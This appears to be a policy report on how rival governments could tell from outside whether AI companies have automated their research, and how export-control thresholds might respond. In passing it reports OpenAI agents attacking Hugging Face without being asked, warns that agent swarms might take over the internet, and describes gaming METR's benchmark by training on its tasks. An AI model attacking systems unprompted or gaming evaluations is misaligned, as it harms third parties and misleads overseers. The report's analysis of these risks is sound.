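Beijing knows more than Washington about its rival's research process, but less about its rival's models. American developers keep their best models' weights secret but publish a lot about how they do their research. Anyone in Beijing can read how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes, or that METR thinks the company's pace has doubled. Leading Chinese developers often publish their weights, so Washington can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it for as long as it likes, but it has very few figures on how much of the work at those companies AI does.

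### Outside signs, ranked

This table lists the main outside signs in order, starting with those that reveal most about automation:

| Sign | What it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Results from unreleased models | What AI can already do inside the company | The company chooses what to publish |
| Slope of released models' scores | Whether models are improving faster | Arrives late and doesn't show the cause |
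| Hiring | Whether progress still depends on adding people | Companies may hire more people because AI makes each one more productive |
| Chip purchases | The most AI researchers a company could run | Most of the chips may do other work |
| Data-centre size and power | The same limit, less precisely | The same |
| Falling publication | That a company has something to protect | Ordinary commercial secrecy looks the same |

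The best example of the first sign came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, as Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems with very little human help.

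A foreign analyst could learn from this that OpenAI had a model capable of original research before anyone outside could test it. What the manuscripts imply about AI research is less clear, because software can often check a proof, while an experiment on a new training method needs chips, time and someone to judge whether the result matters. The analyst also wouldn't know how much computing power OpenAI had used, so they couldn't tell whether it had enough to run the model on its own research every day.

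A rival government can easily follow a company's hiring through job adverts and staff profiles. If the company's scores rose faster while its research staff stopped growing, the cause might be AI doing more of the research, but it might also be extra chips. Continued hiring doesn't rule out automation either, because a researcher who directs twenty AI agents is worth more to the company than one who works alone.

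A drop in publication can reveal secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. He was right, and the silence was informative because physicists had published freely until shortly before. Many AI companies became secretive for commercial reasons well before AI did much of their research, so their silence now shows very little about how far they have automated it. If a Chinese developer that normally publishes its weights and methods suddenly stopped, the US government would learn more, though the reason might still be commercial.

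### What a data centre shows from outside

Large data centres are hard to hide. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), an essay from the Center for AI Safety, points out that the biggest ones give off too much heat to go underground easily. Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment and electrical connections, then use that figure to estimate how many chips it holds. An Nvidia H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so a 100-megawatt site could hold about 70,000 of them. Records of chip purchases improve the estimate, since newer chips do more work with the same power.

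But the same chips can train a model, run experiments, serve customers or run research agents. If a company moved 14,000 of those 70,000 chips from serving customers to running research agents, the building would look the same. No satellite could have detected the 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute that went to coding agents.

Someone with detailed data from the electricity grid might be able to infer a little more. In a large training run, thousands of chips pause and restart together, which makes the site's power use swing. These swings could help distinguish training from other work. But research agents and customers' chatbots both run finished models, so their power use looks much more alike.

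Capacity is still useful for ruling things out, because a company can't run more automated researchers than its chips allow. This works better for Beijing than for Washington, which also has to guess how many chips Chinese companies have smuggled or rented abroad.

### METR's tests of public models

A foreign government can learn little from buildings about how companies use them, so it depends heavily on tests of released models. METR publishes the best-known tests, and both rival governments can read the results.

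METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the original method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. A model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

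METR needs tasks that the model fails in order to place the 50% point, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. If time horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged that the model was roughly on the existing trend, citing as support a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic that a foreign government would not have had.

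METR therefore built a harder set of tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks that require judgement. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review.

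The models did much worse when the work needed judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Designing useful tests is part of METR's own research, so this result bears directly on research automation. It suggests that scores on checkable tasks can rise steeply while models remain poor at judging what is worth doing.

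Tests like these get more expensive as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates the cost of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Timing two people on each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, the equivalent tasks a year later would take 256 hours each, or more than six weeks of full-time work, and the timing alone would cost eight times as much. METR could estimate the times instead, but the results would be less certain. Tasks that require judgement also need people to mark them.

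The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single score. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis did not test whether METR hired stronger people for its harder tasks, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they are and progress look slower.

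AI's performance on real work may also follow a different trend from its benchmark scores. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons that analysts had extrapolated from benchmark scores. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. If it is, a foreign analyst who relied on the benchmarks would overestimate both AI's ability to do research and how fast that ability was improving.

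Epoch AI's own trial supports the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's capability index, on tasks from the organization's everyday work. None met the standard the organization sets for employees.

### How unreleased models delay the picture

Even a perfect test of a public model would describe the company as it was some time ago. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It wrote these observations on 23 September, before the model's release, and published them 47 days later, on 9 November. If Anthropic was working at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in those 47 days as it used to make in about three months. METR had tested an early version, so Anthropic's researchers may have had a better one by then.

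Models that first appear in public take even longer to evaluate. A METR time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models because it has too few staff.

Outsiders see a company's progress late if there is a steady delay between internal use and release, and they also misjudge its pace if the delay changes. Suppose a company's internal models started improving twice as fast two months ago, and over the next six months the company gradually lengthens the delay from two months to five. In those six months, outsiders see only three months of internal progress, all of it at double speed. That looks like six months of ordinary progress, so they conclude that the pace hasn't changed.

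| Delay before release | True pace inside | Pace outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at two months | 2 | 2, but two months late |
| Grows from two to five months over half a year | 2 | 1 |
| Shrinks from five to two months over half a year | 1 | 1.5 |

The last row shows a false alarm. A company that released its models early to beat a competitor could seem to have sped up its research by half.

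Washington must also wait longer to measure progress at Chinese developers that rarely release major models, because measuring the new pace after a change requires at least two releases. Moonshot releases a major model every six months, so the wait there would be between six months and a year.

AI companies can also get more out of their models than the public can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says they run their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than ordinary users. That figure is rough, but if a model does better research when it can make thousands of attempts, tests with an ordinary user's compute will understate what it does for its developer.

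### What spies could add

Espionage could fill some of these gaps. A rival would gain most from stealing scores for unreleased models and records of how a company divides its computing power. METR saw this information at Anthropic but could not publish most of it. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax" and think a well-resourced state could obtain their information.

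A rival government that obtained the documents would still not know for certain what they mean. METR's estimate was very uncertain even though it had the company's cooperation and could interview staff. An intelligence agency with a few stolen spreadsheets and nobody to question about them should expect to do worse.

Stolen evidence goes out of date when an intelligence agency loses its source, and a company that discovers a leak can plant false figures. A government may also be unable to use the evidence publicly without revealing where it came from. In that case, any allies it asks to join its export controls would have to take its word that AI research is accelerating.

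### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

Most of what outsiders learn still comes from the companies, which have reasons both to overstate and to understate their progress. An American developer may overstate it to impress investors or encourage export controls, or understate it to avoid regulation. A Chinese developer can win money and state support by sounding close to self-improving AI, but this may also provoke tighter American controls.

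Governments also have reasons both to overstate and to understate automation. Officials in Washington who want denial can cite rapid automation as proof that it is time to impose it, while those who fear Chinese retaliation would rather play down the pace. Beijing might exaggerate its progress to show that denial has failed, or hide it so that Washington sees no need for further restrictions. A foreign reader can't correct for the bias without knowing which motive is stronger at the time.

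These motives get stronger once policy depends on a particular measure. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about the older tests, notes that the range that mattered contained only 14 tasks, mostly cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning engineering. One or two extra successes could therefore lengthen a model's time horizon considerably. A developer such as DeepSeek could collect similar tasks and train on them. The post doesn't accuse companies of doing this to improve their position on the plot, since they have commercial reasons to train on such tasks, but the training affects the measurement in the same way whatever the motive.

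Lowering a score is even easier, because a company can withhold its best model. If Washington promised to tighten controls whenever Chinese models reached a certain level, Chinese developers would have a good reason to stop releasing models near that level, and Washington would lose its best evidence about them. If the trigger depended on American progress instead, Beijing could follow the same published numbers and stock up on chips as the numbers approached the threshold.

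Data centres and chip purchases are much harder to fake. Unfortunately, they are also among the signs that reveal least about automation.

### "Superintelligence Strategy" and its red line

A state that believes its rival is about to move far ahead in AI can do more than withhold technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that such a state would threaten to sabotage the rival's project. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

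The resulting standoff has been called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other would retaliate, but MAIM relies on preemption. A rival state would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, and could escalate to open cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage is supposed to deter states from seeking AI dominance.

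The main red line under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and colleagues' term for fully autonomous AI research, or full recursive self-improvement. A rival therefore has to judge from outside whether people still do part of the research, which is harder than judging whether models are improving faster.

Hendrycks and Khoja summarise several critics' objections to this point. Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals can't observe each other's progress well and that sudden jumps could surprise them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues worry that bad intelligence would lead a state to attack too early. David Abecassis argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. The forum post *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* adds that the uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely and that the threats don't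 lead to a stable equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. That seems right, but it doesn't make it any easier for a government to tell whether a rival has crossed the red line.

They reply to Abecassis that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence. Outside observers would use up much of that time, because they need about five months of scores to recognise even a doubled pace, and the release delay adds to that. This would leave time to respond if the recursion took two years, but almost none if it took six months.

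They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that limit lies. This is their best argument, but everyone can see when a country's power grid goes down, while Beijing might see nothing at all if an American company let its agents run the last few steps of research without people. Even the company's own staff might disagree about whether it had happened.

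The red line could also come too late. In August 2026, AI did none of the work at Anthropic entirely on its own, yet METR estimated two months later that the company's pace had roughly doubled. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a recursion might come too close to superintelligence to be a useful limit, and say better transparency would let states agree on earlier limits.

On one view, a rival that refuses inspections and protects its project against sabotage confirms that its intentions are hostile. But companies also need strong security to prevent theft of their model weights and research secrets, and a denial strategy depends on preventing that theft. The Chinese government could find it hard to tell an American company guarding against theft from one preparing a bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage,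 only missiles would be left as a threat, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

### What mutual inspection could add

Both governments could reduce the guesswork by letting each other check. Hendrycks and Khoja mention location verification for chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Location checks would mainly improve estimates of computing capacity, which are already among the more reliable estimates. Inspections could show how much of that capacity runs research agents, which can't be observed from outside.

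If two countries agreed that research agents would use no more than 20% of the computing power at their largest sites, inspectors could check this by classifying a random sample of computing jobs, weighted by size. If the true share were 20%, a sample of 200 jobs would usually give an estimate within about six percentage points of it, which is accurate enough to detect a large breach.

Classifying the jobs would be much harder than counting them. A company could route its research through what looked like a customer's account, so inspectors would have to look at what the agents were doing, and might learn the company's methods. An AI inspector that reported only each job's category could reduce that risk, if both sides trusted it. Inspectors would also have to know about every large site, including rented ones in other countries.

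Denial makes such an agreement harder to reach. Location checks would reveal any restricted chips that Chinese companies had smuggled in, so Beijing would give Washington the evidence it needs to enforce its controls. Beijing would probably want some of those controls lifted in return.

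## Setting a threshold for denial

No government seems to have published a level of research automation at which it would deny a rival country advanced AI. AI companies have set such levels to decide when they need stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had reached its own level, so its experience is the closest thing to a test of using one as a trigger.

### The thresholds companies use

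According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic had pledged to stop training any model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. In February 2026 it replaced that pledge with more flexible responses. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

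Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, the company can reach its threshold for automated AI research in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is a doubled pace of progress, on these conditions:

- Anthropic observes the doubling or expects it.
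- The pace is twice what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it sustained without that help over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example, training compute and software efficiency each normally triple in a year, which together improve models ninefold. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year. If training compute still only tripled, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which would normally take three years.

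The result also depends on the baseline, which was 2018–2024 in the March 2025 version of the policy and is the fastest sustained stretch in the July 2026 version. If that stretch was 1.25 times as fast as METR's baseline period, METR's estimate of 1.9 falls to about 1.5.

OpenAI set its thresholds in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind set its own in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

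| Developer | Lower or pace-based threshold | Threshold for full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the earlier pace | Models could replace the whole research staff |
| OpenAI | AI helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated progress (no number given) | AI could do the work of any AI research team at Google at similar cost |

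A company working at twice its old pace would meet Anthropic's threshold and arguably Google DeepMind's, but would be far short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. If a government borrowed one of these definitions, its choice could therefore determine whether it judged that the company had crossed the threshold.

All three companies use their thresholds to decide on safeguards, and none of the thresholds affects export policy. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans outside reviews of its risk reports and unusually ambitious security research. The security work overlaps with denial, because protecting model weights against the best-resourced attackers also keeps the weights from rival states.

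### How Anthropic came to meet its threshold

In August, Anthropic put its acceleration below 2. METR later found it plausible that the company had crossed that threshold by 15 July, but Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. METR also agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so crossing the threshold would not have meant immediate danger.

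According to Zinner, Anthropic then revised its securities filing twice in about two weeks. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had crossed it.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors in a filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and what it expected from future models. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the system card covers a single model and the filing covers the company's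 overall progress.

Acting on expectations avoids the long wait for test scores, but outsiders can't check the decision. Anthropic did not name the future models or give the size or date of the acceleration it expected, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. If a government adopted the same rule, officials who already wanted to restrict chips could justify doing so by saying they expected a doubling.

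### What a state would need to show

Before cutting off a rival, a government needs better evidence than a doubled pace of progress at one company. If it acts too early, its country loses sales and leverage and may face retaliation. A company that acts too early on its own threshold mostly spends more on safeguards than it had to.

A threshold for denial would need evidence that progress is compounding, meaning its pace keeps rising even after allowing for growth in staff and computing. Anthropic's condition about even greater acceleration covers this, but only as a judgement about what seems likely.

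A threshold for denial would also need evidence about the rival, which complicates the argument for a trigger. If Chinese developers start falling further behind, that supports the idea of a self-reinforcing lead, but the leader is also pulling away without stricter controls. If they keep up, as they seem to be doing on general benchmarks, the lead is not reinforcing itself, yet supporters of denial would call this the moment to act. Before choosing a trigger, a government has to decide whether it wants to protect a growing lead or create one.

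Finally, controls need time to work. A halt in chip sales takes about nine months to halve a rival's computing power. If a government wants that to happen before the leader's pace of progress reaches four times the old one, it can use the growth model from earlier in the report to calculate the pace at which it has to act. The calculation assumes that β is 1, software efficiency normally triples each year, all progress comes from software, and AI does all the research.

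| Time the government needs | r = 1.1 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months (controls only) | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 14 months (plus 5 to recognise a doubling) | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 22 months (plus the 13 it took in Anthropic's case) | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

A threshold of twice the old pace is about right if r is 1.2 and the government needs 14 months. If r is 1.4 and the delays are those in Anthropic's case, the government would have to act at 0.9 times the old pace, before any acceleration has begun. If r is below 1, progress never reaches four times the old pace on its own, so the government has nothing to pre-empt. Published estimates of r cover all these values, so no one can currently calculate where the threshold should be.

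### Testing a line at 2

METR's main analysis estimated Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Whether that counts as passing a threshold of 2 depends on how much proof the government requires. The last column assumes that later estimates will have about the same relative uncertainty as this one.

| Rule | Decision at 1.9 | Estimate needed to act |
|---|---|---|
| Act unless the data rule out a doubling | Act | 1.4 |
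| Act when the best estimate reaches 2 | Wait | 2.0 |
| Act only when the data rule out anything less than a doubling | Wait | 2.5 |

If r is 1.2, the pace takes about 19 months to rise from 1.4 to 2.5, so two governments could agree on the threshold and the data and still act about a year and a half apart.

A government could instead ask how likely it is that the pace has at least doubled. If 1.9 is the median estimate and the interval covers 95% of the probability, the chance is about 40%. This figure does not account for uncertainty from the choice of models and benchmarks.

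Whether a 40% chance of being right is enough to act on depends on how much harm would come from acting too late or too early. Acting is worthwhile if the chance of being right multiplied by the harm of acting too late exceeds the chance of being wrong multiplied by the harm of acting too early. At 40%, acting is worthwhile if acting too late would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as acting too early.

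But a doubled pace is only part of the case for denial. Suppose there is also an even chance that progress is compounding, and an even chance that the compounding favours the leader. If these chances are independent, the probability that all three conditions hold is 10%, and denial is worthwhile only if acting too late would do more than nine times as much harm as acting unnecessarily. Someone who expects the winner to gain lasting dominance could easily accept that ratio, but someone who expects ordinary commercial competition would find it far too high.

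The harms of waiting and of acting early are hard to compare because they arrive at different times. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the United States has 12 times China's computing power in 2027 under strict enforcement and 7 times under a transactional policy. If the American total is the same in both, Chinese companies would have 1.7 times as much computing power under the transactional policy. By Greenblatt's formula, their software progress would then be about 27% faster, if the same share of computing power went to experiments. That speedup is the harm of waiting if 2027 turns out to be the decisive year. The main harm of acting early comes later, if controls push China to build a chip industry faster than it otherwise would have.

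A government that imposes controls early can reverse some of the damage by lifting them. But Chinese customers who have switched to Huawei may not come back, and any factories China built because of the controls will keep producing chips.

### A level, a trend or several measures

A fixed level is the easiest trigger to explain and announce, but it depends on the baseline and can go off for the wrong reason. The arrival of reasoning models, for example, could have set one off. A rising trend is better evidence of compounding. It is also less sensitive to a constant error, because an estimate that is always 20% too high still shows whether the pace is rising.

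The drawback is that a statistically clear rise could take months to appear. If the next estimate is independent of METR's and equally uncertain, it would have to be near 3 for the rise from 1.9 to be clear. With r at 1.2, the pace would take about ten months to reach that level. Repeated estimates based on the same benchmarks share many of their errors, so a smaller rise might be statistically clear.

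An apparent trend can also come from changes in the data behind the estimates. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic put its acceleration at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before he wrote. Plotting that figure with the later estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 would show a steep climb, but much of it could come from better data.

Combining measures can reduce both false alarms and missed warnings. Suppose a government follows three measures with independent errors, such as the pace of progress, researcher uplift and the computing power that research agents use, and each has a 20% chance of a false alarm and a 70% chance of detecting real compounding.

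| Rule | False alarm | Detects compounding |
|---|---|---|
| Any one measure | 49% | 97% |
| At least two | 10% | 78% |
| All three | 1% | 34% |

Requiring two of the three measures is better on both counts than relying on one, but in practice their errors would not be independent. All three would use data from the same few companies, and a company that wanted controls on its rivals could push all of them up together. A government would benefit most from adding a measure the companies don't control, such as how far Chinese models lag on private benchmarks.

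The response can also come in stages. Anthropic suggests adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that would trigger weaker versions of its safeguards. A government could similarly demand confidential data at a pace of 1.5, prepare rules and warn allies once a second measure gave a similar result, and stop chip sales only if the pace kept rising. This would make early mistakes less harmful, but it would also give the rival time to stock up on chips.

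Nothing would force a government to keep to its threshold. Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause when keeping it might have meant falling behind competitors, and a government facing angry chipmakers or Chinese retaliation would have similar reasons to redefine its threshold. Putting the threshold in law would make it harder to redefine, but would also make it harder to replace a benchmark that had stopped working.

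### Amodei's case for slowing down behind controls

Amodei wants the leading AI companies to slow down, and thinks export controls make that possible. His reasons, given in September, were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among democratic countries on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

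In November, Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles. Three would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give independent evaluators a place inside the company. The other two, speed limits and pacing, would slow development. Speed limits are meant to stop companies from reaching the point where models build their successors without people. Pacing is broader and requires companies to take enough time to make each advance safe, while outside evaluators confirm that it is. Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

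This is why he wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls". As Rhodium Group summarises the logic, if self-improvement is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too.

An example shows how much the controls would have to achieve. Suppose American and Chinese developers both work at twice their old pace, and the Americans are three months ahead. That lead equals six months of progress at the old pace. The United States then adopts a speed limit, and China doesn't. Halving China's chips would reduce its overall pace by about 18%, according to the earlier estimate for research in which people still supply the labour.

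| American speed limit | China's chips | Time until the lead is gone | Delay in American progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | Unchanged | 6 months | 3 months |
| Old pace | Halved | 9 months | 5 months |
| 1.5 times old pace | Unchanged | 12 months | 3 months |
| 1.5 times old pace | Halved | 42 months | 10 months |

The last column shows the extra time for safety work. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Without chip controls, American developers gain only three months before China catches up, however mild or strict the limit. With half the chips withheld and a mild limit, they gain about ten months. These results support Amodei's claim that slowing down and controlling chips belong together, though even this combination gains slightly less than a year. The calculation also leaves out how much Chinese developers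 learn from American models. If American progress slowed, Chinese progress might slow too, and the lead would last longer.

The best objection is that the plan's two halves work against each other, because Amodei is asking Beijing to cooperate on safety while Washington deliberately holds back Chinese industry. Beijing could reasonably see an American speed limit as a temporary arrangement that protects the American lead, and refuse to slow down. Amodei would presumably answer that Beijing also has reason to fear losing control of AI, and that controls give Washington something to bargain with. But the controls are not much use in a negotiation if Washington will not trade them away.

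Commercial motives make the plan harder to judge. Export controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a speed limit could protect companies that are already ahead. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics see such warnings as a business strategy, with Anthropic inviting regulation of frontier AI while still racing to build it. But speed limits would also slow Anthropic's own research, which makes purely selfish motives less likely.

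### Huang's case for selling

Huang has argued for the opposite policy. According to Rhodium Group, he and others who see recursive self-improvement as ordinary progress argue that tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance instead of keeping China dependent on American computing. Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026, and the company has since set up a board committee on national security and export compliance (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia adds board oversight of national security and export compliance*). Nvidia earned money from the policy he recommended, but people with no financial interest in it share parts of his view.

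The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he saw continued progress that might or might not speed up, but no game changer. He added that the increase in AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train".

METR's assessment is harder to dismiss than code counts because it measures the models themselves, but a doubled pace is still compatible with Huang's view. Reasoning models also improved about two to three times as fast as their predecessors, and that didn't give any country a decisive lead. If the current acceleration doesn't either, the United States will have given up Chinese revenue for very little benefit.

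His claim about self-reliance also has support in China. *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who predicted that tighter restrictions would not stop Chinese technology and could prompt more homegrown innovation. Beijing has an interest in persuading Washington that controls don't work, so this is weak evidence by itself.

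The most serious problem for Huang's argument is that Beijing is already pursuing self-reliance. Rhodium Group says it is trying to do without American chips, even though Chinese companies still want them. If China will replace American chips as soon as it can whatever Washington does, continued sales will create little lasting dependence and give China more computing power in the meantime.

Dependence also gives leverage only if Washington is willing to use it. A chip that Nvidia has sold keeps working after relations break down, but an American cloud provider can end a rental within days. Huang's argument is therefore stronger for renting than for selling. Renting could also be combined with a trigger, so that Chinese companies lose access to American chips once research starts to compound. Before then, though, they could use the rented chips to train their own automated researchers, and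 they would have a strong reason to build replacements for the American chips.

### The case for acting before any signal

Some supporters of denial think it is a mistake to wait for a trigger. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many tech hawks argue that full recursive self-improvement may be months away and that any delay in tightening controls risks losing the American lead in computing. The calculation of how early a government has to act gives this argument some support, because waiting for a trigger is unsafe if returns to research are high and the government needs almost two years to act.

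Early action also avoids the problem of evidence, because a government can count chips much more easily than it can measure research automation. The November rule on rented computing, for example, did not depend on measuring automation.

A government that denies advanced AI to a rival without waiting for a signal has no good way to tell when the policy has failed. If China keeps up, supporters can blame smuggling and ask for stricter controls, and if China falls behind, they can say the controls are working. The government could reduce this problem by committing to a test, such as whether controls have widened Chinese models' lag on private benchmarks by a certain date. It would still need reliable measures, but of the results of denial rather than the reason for it.

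Early denial also does the most harm if automation spreads gradually into the 2030s, which sceptics consider likely. China would then have years to build its own chip industry, and the United States would have used up its leverage before it mattered.

### The case for agreement instead

Acceleration could also be a reason to seek cooperation with the rival. *Against racing to AGI*, which makes the fullest case for this among the works discussed so far, argues that racing increases the risk of catastrophe, that winning might not bring lasting dominance, and that international cooperation could achieve most of what a race is supposed to achieve. On this view, evidence of compounding makes denial more dangerous, because a country that fears permanent defeat has more reason to cut corners on safety, steal model weights or attack data centres.

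A joint limit would also solve the arithmetic problem in Amodei's plan. If both countries return to the old pace, neither catches the other, and the extra time for safety work no longer depends on how effective chip controls are. Amodei has praised the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China, but a hotline is a much weaker measure than a limit on research.

The strongest reply is that neither country could tell whether the other was cheating. From outside a data centre, research agents look like chatbots serving customers. A country that secretly kept going at twice the old pace would erase a three-month calendar lead in six months if the capability lead was worth six months of old progress, as in the earlier example, or in three months if that lead had already shrunk by half. Inspections could probably detect large breaches, but Beijing would have to let inspectors into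 its data centres, and Washington into Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

Conditional promises could lower the risk for whichever side moves first. Anthropic, for example, already promises its competitors that it will follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also recommends that developers defend their weights against states outside a credible safety regime, but not treat the regime's participants as threats to each other's weights. A similar arrangement between countries would let China earn access to technology by accepting inspections and limits, with controls returning if it broke those terms.

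Such a deal would need its own trigger, because both sides would have to agree on what counts as a breach. They would measure the same things as a government deciding on denial, with the same uncertainty, but each side would have agreed to show the other its evidence.
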